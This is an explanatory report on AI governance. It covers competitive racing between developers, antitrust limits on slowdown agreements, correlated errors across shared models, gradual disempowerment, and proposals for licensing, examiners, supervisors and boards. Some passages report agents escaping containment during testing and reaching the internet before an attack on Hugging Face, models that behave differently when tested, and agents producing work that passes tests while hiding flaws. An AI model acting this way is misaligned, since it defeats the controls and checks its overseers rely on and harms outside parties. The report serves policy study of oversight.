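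To see how this pressure works, suppose two companies compete for $6 billion in profit. They split it equally if they develop AI at the same speed, but if only one races ahead, that company takes it all. Each company that races also makes an accident more likely, which adds $2 billion to both companies' expected losses from lawsuits and lost trust. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

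| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −2, B: 4 |
| **A races** | A: 4, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B slows down, A makes $4 billion by racing and $3 billion by slowing down. If B races, A loses $1 billion by racing and $2 billion by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and each loses $1 billion, although each would have made $3 billion if both had slowed down.

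Racing always wins a company $3 billion more of the market. If *d* is the damage, in billions of dollars, that a company's racing does to itself, it will race whenever *d* is less than 3. But if both companies race, each ends up with 3 − 2*d*, which is less than the 3 each would get if neither raced, whenever *d* is above zero. A law that made companies pay for more of the harm they cause could raise *d* enough to stop the race, and so could an agreement that each company could check and someone could enforce. The table leaves out harm to the public, which may be far larger than the companies' own losses.

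Real companies have more freedom than the two in the table because they can watch each other and respond. A company can slow down alone for a while, as OpenAI did when it paused training of its most capable models two weeks after Amodei's essay. But waiting is expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, and investors expect a return on that spending.

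Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown could help the leader keep its lead, even if its concern about safety is sincere. The companies' statements also included no binding limit. No legislature or regulator chose the present pace of AI development, so each company can blame its rivals for it and no official has to justify it.

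### Can competitors agree to slow down?

An agreement would change the incentives, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreeing to improve products more slowly could violate it, much as agreeing to raise prices would. Concern for safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

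On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on behalf of other paying users across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they want an injunction and triple damages, and rely almost entirely on public statements by the companies' leaders.

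Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the joint work as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

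The suit has obvious weaknesses. Saying that a rival is right is not the same as agreeing with it on a speed, and the subscribers will have to show that they received a worse product than they otherwise would have. Companies may also lawfully ask the government for rules, as the subscribers accept. They object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", and think each company should decide for itself to be careful. But the payoff table shows why a company that wants to be careful may still race.

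People who want safer AI disagree about a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the requested exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. The scope matters because companies could use safety talks to divide up customers or delay a rival's product.

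In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For instance, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. That may be enough for sharing test methods or warnings about attacks, but it is less likely to be enough for a joint limit on how fast models improve. The department's opinion also would not stop customers from suing. A US waiver would not resolve the antitrust question abroad, and Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has no body that companies could ask for a similar waiver.

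An antitrust waiver alone would let companies set the pace jointly but give the public no more say in it. Congress could attach conditions, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which protects some agreements between competitors but requires officials to supervise the meetings and the attorney general to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. A law that set the pace directly would need no agreement between companies, and legislators would have to defend the chosen pace to voters. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

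### When many institutions use the same model

Shared models can cause a collective problem even if nobody is racing. Suppose five employers use software to screen job applications, and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is:

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If all five employers use the same model in the same way, they make the same mistakes, and the chance that all five wrongly reject an applicant is 1 in 10. Each employer's error rate is still 10 per cent, so an auditor who examined only one employer would notice no difference. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can no longer get a job by applying to the other four.

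Buying from different developers may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models, using multiple-choice tests and a task of matching résumés to jobs. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, and so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

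The study measured how similar the models' mistakes were, not how many rejected applicants deserved a job. Newer models also make fewer mistakes on such tests. The result for accurate models is still worrying, because employers have good reason to choose them. It also suggests that using one model to check another's work is less reliable than it seems.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text. Some people received wrong results from every system available, and when one system improved, the improvement seldom helped them.

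Human recruiters share prejudices too, so five employers would not decide entirely independently even without a shared model. A shared model has the advantage that its developer can correct a mistake for every employer at once. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and each employer sees only its own applicants.

One American lawsuit tests whether the supplier should be held responsible. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He accuses Workday of discriminating by race, age and disability, which it denies. In 2024 a federal judge let him pursue Workday as an agent of the employers, and in 2025 she let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants. This approach could make a supplier answer for a pattern that no single employer can see. But it depends on discrimination law, which would not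 help someone rejected by five employers because a model misread an unusual career.

### A gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a much larger effect in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or any group seizing power. Their argument has several steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot function without people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and share it.
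2. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more of this work, competition pushes firms and governments to use it. Those that keep people in charge fall behind.
3. Institutions then need people less, so strikes, boycotts and protests have less effect, and governments have less reason to respond.
4. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money from AI can use it to influence politics and culture, for example, and so weaken rules that would protect people's influence.
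5. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if most of them wanted to.

Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens, and many are less responsive to the public. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that does not depend on its citizens' work will not necessarily ignore them.

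Critics object that people would still own the AI companies and could still vote. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet governments are very careful not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, and that property and voting rights last only as long as institutions respect them. Shares in AI companies are also very unevenly distributed, so ownership might protect only a few people's influence.

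Another objection is that AI systems that reliably did what their users wanted could warn people about the danger and help them organise against it. It is a serious one, because it suggests that the underlying problem is unreliable AI. But the payoff table still applies if both companies have perfectly obedient AI. Each manager might correctly conclude that replacing staff is best for their firm and still dislike a world in which every firm does it.

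The argument's main weakness is a lack of evidence. Machines have replaced much human labour since the eighteenth century, while voting rights and wages grew over the long run. The paper argues that AI is different because it could replace thinking as well as physical work, leaving people fewer new jobs to move into. That is plausible, but the paper does not show how quickly citizens' influence would decline or when the loss would become permanent. If the argument is right, nobody could sue over the result, because no court awards damages when a government listens to citizens less than it used to.

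### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

One of the risks was governance failure, when rules and oversight do not keep up with AI. The experts estimated that, if companies and governments carried on as usual, governance failure had about a 14 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years, and competition between developers or states had about a 17 per cent chance. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

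For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues warn that shared responsibility can become an "accountability sink", in which nobody takes responsibility because everyone shares it. They also fear that the two most responsible groups could fail together, because competition gives developers a reason to take less care and to lobby for weaker rules, which governments may then accept. Responsibility for governance failure is especially hard to assign, because the governments that should correct it are among those failing.

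The percentages are better evidence of how concerned the participants were than of what will happen. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they rated only risks they knew well. Such experts often give disasters higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Their view of who is responsible is also partly a moral judgment, which more data would not settle. Still, they thought practical, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition to about 7 per cent, one of the largest falls in the study.

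### Monitoring AI as central banks monitor finance

Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, supervisors focused on whether each bank was sound and paid too little attention to the risk that many banks had made similar bets and could fail together. Central banks and other authorities now also monitor the financial system as a whole, an approach called macroprudential supervision. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposed a similar approach for AI. The plan covers models that developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

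Developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse. It would look for links between the reports and pass them to expert groups with plans prepared in advance. If testers found a way to trick one company's agents, other companies could then check theirs before someone used the same trick.

Each internal model would also get three scores:

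- **Possible damage.** This is the computing power used to train the model, multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a company connected a model to more systems and its reach rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score would be five times higher, although the model itself had not changed.
- **Testing.** Hours of testing count for more if the testers are independent and have good access. With equally independent testers, 1,000 hours through an ordinary interface would count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to the model would count as 300.
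- **Robustness.** This measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure.

A model with worse scores would need stronger isolation, more audits or slower deployment. An index would track test results and how fast the total possible damage was rising at the most important developers. If the index surged, all of these developers would have to tighten their safeguards, much as banks may have to hold more capital during a lending boom. This would help with the problem in the payoff table, because a careful company would know that its rivals faced the same delay.

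The index would also make it clearer who must answer for the pace of AI. The authority running the index could decide not to act on a surge, but would have to respond to the figures in public. A legislature could then question a named official about that decision.

The measurements need a lot of work. Mehta describes the weights for testing as placeholders. The index scores autonomy and reach against the most advanced systems, so this part of it might not change if every developer made its agents twice as autonomous. Its direct tests of dangerous abilities could catch some of that increase. Unlike a bank's capital, extra hours of testing cannot cover losses after an accident.

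The proposal starts with a voluntary pilot, and neither of the two American agencies Mehta suggests can compel developers to report incidents. A company that expected a bad score could stay out. The plan also wouldn't measure whether employers were rejecting the same applicants or whether people were losing political influence. Measuring those effects would require different statistics, such as how often several institutions reject the same people.

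### Don't governments already answer for the economy?

Voters blame governments for recessions, which no single company causes. Presidents and prime ministers lose office over inflation that they only partly control. Climate change has billions of contributors, but in 2019 the Dutch supreme court ordered the government to cut national emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had argued that the country's share of global emissions was tiny, but the court held that the country must do its part.

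These examples show that accountability does not require a single culprit, because a government can answer for how it manages a problem it did not cause. It can already use taxes, labour law and competition policy to influence how AI changes work and who benefits, and voters can remove it if they dislike the results. If employment collapsed because firms replaced workers with AI, ministers could hardly escape blame by saying that every firm had acted legally.

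Holding governments accountable for the economy depends on institutions that took decades to build. Statisticians publish unemployment and inflation figures every month, and central banks can change interest rates. No government publishes a comparable measure of how dangerous AI development has become or how often different models make the same mistakes. The US government also lacks clear legal power to slow the training of a new model, though voters can fairly blame Congress for not granting that power.

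Voters are best at punishing harm they can feel. Almost everyone notices higher prices, but an applicant rejected by five employers may never learn that all five used the same model. In the November midterms, AI seems to have decided few votes outside local contests over data centres. Political accountability has limits even when scientists can measure the problem. Global emissions were still rising more than thirty years after governments signed the first climate treaty, partly because each country gains by leaving the cuts to others.

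Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to correct through elections. A central bank that reacts too late to inflation can usually still bring it down. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, voters would have to act while governments still need their work and taxes, probably before most people had noticed they were losing influence.

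## Which proposals would close the gaps, and what speaks against them?

In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress published two proposals that would let the US government stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. Other reformers would rely on private examiners, a supervisor inside each company or an independent board. Some critics think more central control would do more harm than good.

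### A licence before release

Under a licensing system, a company needs official approval before it does something risky. Three members of the House released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic has privately offered legislators its own draft bill, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

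| Proposal | Who would test models | When the government could block a model | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before any release, by refusing approval | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it seems unacceptably dangerous | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | If it is dangerous | Remain |
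| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | If it poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Some lapse |

A licence mainly supplies timely consequences, one of the four conditions for political accountability, because officials can act before anyone is harmed. It also gives officials better information, since a company that wants approval has to produce the evidence. Licensing has had support in both parties for some time. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers take part in a federal evaluation programme before selling advanced models (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

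A licence required only for releases would not cover prototypes like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would also test models before a company deployed them internally. Those tests might have come too late for OpenAI, whose agents escaped during training and testing, but on-site evaluators might have noticed the warnings. The bill would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. The limit could apply to every developer, so a careful company would not fall behind its rivals by obeying it.

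The bill's main backers are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Maloy says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use. But most of the rules would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes similar powers in a July bill. Without evaluators in place, though, the secretary might not hear about an emergency in time.

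Licensing works best when officials know what to test. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the FDA's accountability arrangements as strong, partly because the agency reviews evidence before authorising devices and can order recalls. But most of those devices do one narrow job, such as reading scans, and none used generative AI. No comparable test can show that a general-purpose model is safe. Supporters of licensing can reply that a bank gets its licence without proving it will never fail. A regulator could start with questions it can answer, such as whether agents under test can reach the internet and who can shut them down.

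Under Anthropic's draft, officials could block a model only when a catastrophe is imminent. That would avoid much of this uncertainty and protect companies from arbitrary orders. But the threshold resembles the one in California's SB 53, and the Hugging Face attack would probably not have met it.

### Private examiners with a government licence

A government that cannot hire enough experts could license private ones. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would license and oversee organisations that examine the largest developers. Federal and participating state attorneys general could enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the examiners were still independent of the AI industry.

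This approach has the broadest support. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing calls by policymakers, industry leaders and advocates for independent assessment. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel also lists licensed private supervisors among its options. But supporters disagree about state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, backed the July bill because it would set uniform standards instead of "a fifty-state patchwork". The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force, and its former Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it.

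Licensed examiners would mainly supply information, and unlike METR, they would not need a company's invitation. Anthropic's draft would require an evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

Anthropic's draft would also let companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That condition may not be enough to keep evaluators independent. Before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies were registered with a federal regulator, and banks paid them to rate mortgage securities. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An AI examiner with only five or six possible customers would have even more reason to please them. The regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning an examiner to each company.

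The government would still need its own experts to check the examiners. The US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes of that plane killed 346 people.

### A supervisor who can order a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues object that an evaluator who can only report is an auditor, even when working inside the company. They want a supervisor inside each frontier developer, modeled on bank supervision.

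| | Bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic | Proposed AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right | By agreement with the company | By contract at first, later by law |
| Funding | The state or a levy on banks | No payment from Anthropic for the November assessment | A common fund that all participating developers pay into |
| Strongest power | Withdrawing the bank's licence | Publishing its findings, with redactions | Stopping a training run, a release or the use of agents |

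At the largest American banks, federal examiners work on site year-round. They usually begin with a question or a warning, and banks respond because they know an order or a blocked dividend may follow.

A levy on banks does not make their supervisor independent if they can choose which supervisor to pay. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis.

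Under the proposal for AI, a supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, and finally to an independent body that runs the common fund. Each would have a deadline. No contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of that body's budget, so the body would need at least five contributors. The supervisor could stop a company from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

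The power over agents would have been useful in 2026. Some of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet at least 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A supervisor who saw the same alerts as OpenAI's staff could have halted the tests, but might also have misjudged the alerts.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wants a law that puts "truly independent monitors" inside every company. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but not the power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a contract because companies could sign one before Congress acts. They point out that New York's banks once supervised one another through a clearing house, which could expel a member that failed its examination. But this did not prevent a severe banking panic in 1907, and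 Congress created a central bank six years later.

If stopping would be expensive, a company could also withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. The paper suggests that investors, insurers and cloud providers refuse to deal with a company that leaves, but acknowledges that this would not keep an unwilling company in the contract. The contract would also do little for democratic control, because only the independent body's members, and not the public, could remove one of their colleagues. The supervisor would have information and the power to impose consequences, but voters could influence it only if a law made it answer to elected officials.

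### What went wrong at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 although its supervisor, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, had extensive powers. From 2018 to 2022 FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank and listed 382 problems that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. Customers withdrew about 110 billion francs in the last three months of 2022, and in March the Swiss government arranged a takeover by the bank's rival UBS over a weekend.

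FINMA had reprimanded the bank and brought several enforcement proceedings, but it never used its strongest power, withdrawing the bank's licence. That is understandable, because closing a global bank could have spread the panic. FINMA could not impose fines, which would have been a less destructive penalty. It later asked for that power and for clearer rules on the responsibility of senior managers.

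An AI supervisor might have the same difficulty. If the only serious sanction were to close OpenAI, which has more than a billion weekly users, no official would want to impose it. Cutting one group of agents off from the internet would be much easier to order and to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also make supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that someone could review them.

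A supervisor that existed only by contract would not have to answer to any parliament. Swiss politicians could at least investigate FINMA, the regulator that supervised Credit Suisse. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the bank's managers were mainly to blame for its collapse, but criticised FINMA for having relaxed the bank's capital requirements.

### Named decisions and two clocks

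Rosenbacke and colleagues make two further proposals that a company could adopt on its own. First, for every important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary. Second, each AI agent would need a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

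This would provide an identifiable decision-maker, which was missing inside OpenAI when unnamed staff let the test continue. It could also make people too cautious, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep a low death rate. The paper proposes judging people by how they decided rather than by the outcome. An executive who considered a warning and answered it in writing would have a defence even if the decision ended badly.

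The company would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a developer finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each, then after two years the developer will have built six models and the team will have checked three. Such a gap would show that unexamined problems may be accumulating, but it would not prove that any model is unsafe, since the length of a check does not determine its quality. The company would therefore have to say in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step.

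Companies could manipulate the figures, for example by starting the first clock late, so the paper proposes that the supervisor keep both clocks. Three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and might gain if companies adopted the idea. Still, the records would be cheap to try and would not require a developer to slow down or reveal how its models work.

### Boards like Meta's

Meta created its Oversight Board in 2020 to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by one of the board's founding members, proposes similar bodies for AI companies. These bodies would be independent of companies and governments, and some of their decisions would be binding.

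Meta's Oversight Board has 21 members from around the world. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. Meta has to comply with the board's rulings on particular posts. In one case, it restored a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. The board's wider recommendations are not binding, but a committee publishes how Meta responds to them.

Meta's Oversight Board has a better record on individual posts than on the company's main decisions. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the company for acting hastily, but could not reverse the new policy. Meta funds the board entirely, through a trust. Just Security argues that this has not compromised the board's independence, but still recommends a fund that the whole industry pays for.

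An AI board could hear complaints about a chatbot's answers, including from users in Nairobi or Manila who have no vote in American elections. That would give some foreigners a forum they now lack. But the board could review only a tiny share of chatbot answers, and it would affect the most important decisions only if the company let it rule on training and releases. Voters would also have no influence over its members, so it would be a poor substitute for a public regulator.

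### Could a government abuse these powers?

A president who could block any AI model could punish a company for its politics. The judge who ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon found that the government had punished the company in this way with far narrower powers. Just Security gives the example of Gabon, which suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying. A government might similarly call a chatbot unsafe because it criticised the president.

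All three congressional bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. That gives voters some indirect influence over it, but little protection against a vindictive president. An independent commission might be safer, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission even though the law allowed their removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

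Congress could reduce the danger by listing the permitted reasons for a stop, making officials publish theirs, and letting a company appeal to a court within days. An emergency order could also lapse unless a separate body renewed it. The government would be involved in AI even without a new legal power, since officials already review new models under an unpublished framework. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise that practice. A company can challenge a written order more easily than a private hint that it might lose federal contracts.

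### Would rules protect the largest companies?

Complying with regulation often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's current annualised revenue, but 10 per cent of a rival's $200 million. The largest developers could therefore support strict rules partly to keep competitors out.

California and New York exempt smaller developers from most duties. But an exemption based on revenue alone is risky, because a new company could train a very dangerous model before it had sold anything. Regulators could instead share the cost of examinations. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared supervisory services for smaller developers, though they accept that some disadvantage would remain.

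Open-weight models are harder to supervise because, once anyone can download a model, regulators have no single company in which to place a supervisor and can't recall every copy. Licensing releases could prevent the most dangerous ones, but it might also leave everyone dependent on a few closed models.

### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of new rules argue that the law already punishes fraud, negligence, hacking and discrimination by employers, whatever tools people use. They also argue that existing regulators understand their own fields, so the FDA is better placed than a new AI agency to judge software that reads X-rays. Finally, they warn that legislators may get detailed rules wrong because the technology changes every few months.

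This argument works well for AI products with a specific use, but less well for general-purpose models. A developer doesn't have to submit a general-purpose model to the FDA, even if the model might attack a hospital's computers during a test. The SAFE AI Act would close part of this gap by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders.

### Resilience instead of control

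Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that controlling developers is the best way to keep people safe. They accept that AI will transform society and its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defences that work even when a model is unsafe or in the wrong hands.

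They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital, for instance, could repair weaknesses in its software, keep copies of its records offline and practise working without computers. These precautions would help against a foreign or stolen model that no American regulator could reach. The earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also warned that restricting access to AI would concentrate power and leave many users exposed to the same faults.

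Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions need serious reform, and they criticise people who resist useful technologies, such as self-driving cars, to protect the status quo. They also question whether AI will soon take over its own development. In their first tests, frontier agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. These results are useful evidence against the fastest forecasts, but an agent that cannot write a good research paper may still be able to break into another company's systems.

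Resilience has its own accountability problem because it depends on work by thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments, which did not choose to develop AI and may not be able to afford the protection. In the United States, AI is becoming part of the core functioning of critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). If a hospital's backups failed during an attack by an AI agent, its managers might be blamed instead of the agent's developer.

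Governments can pursue both approaches. In banking, supervisors try to prevent failures, and deposit insurance protects customers when a bank fails anyway. In the United States, banks pay for this insurance. AI developers could similarly help pay for the defences their products make necessary.

### Judging a system more capable than its examiner

Every form of oversight depends on someone being able to judge what an AI system is doing. Rost compares six arrangements, from software that helps judges sentence offenders to voluntary commitments by frontier developers. One sentencing tool, COMPAS, predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers. Its workings are a trade secret, so making the company disclose them would solve much of the problem. Disclosure achieves less with a frontier model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour, because examiners could have every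 file and still not know how the model would act outside the test.

The comparison cannot show that greater capability caused the weaker oversight. Voluntary commitments are weak partly because companies designed them that way. Rost also rated all six cases alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

Examiners can control some of what a system does even when it is more capable than they are. A chess arbiter can spot an illegal move by a much stronger player. Similarly, an examiner can check whether an agent has internet access, who gave it permission and whether its activity records are complete. Rost finds that the ability to correct or stop a system depends more on good institutional design than some other parts of oversight do.

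But an agent could also do harm while following every rule. For example, it might write software that passes every test but contains a flaw no human reviewer would recognise. Another model could help look for the flaw, but both models might miss the same flaws. If examiners cannot tell whether such work is safe, a regulator could still restrict where the company uses it, which would give the company a commercial reason to make its systems easier to check.
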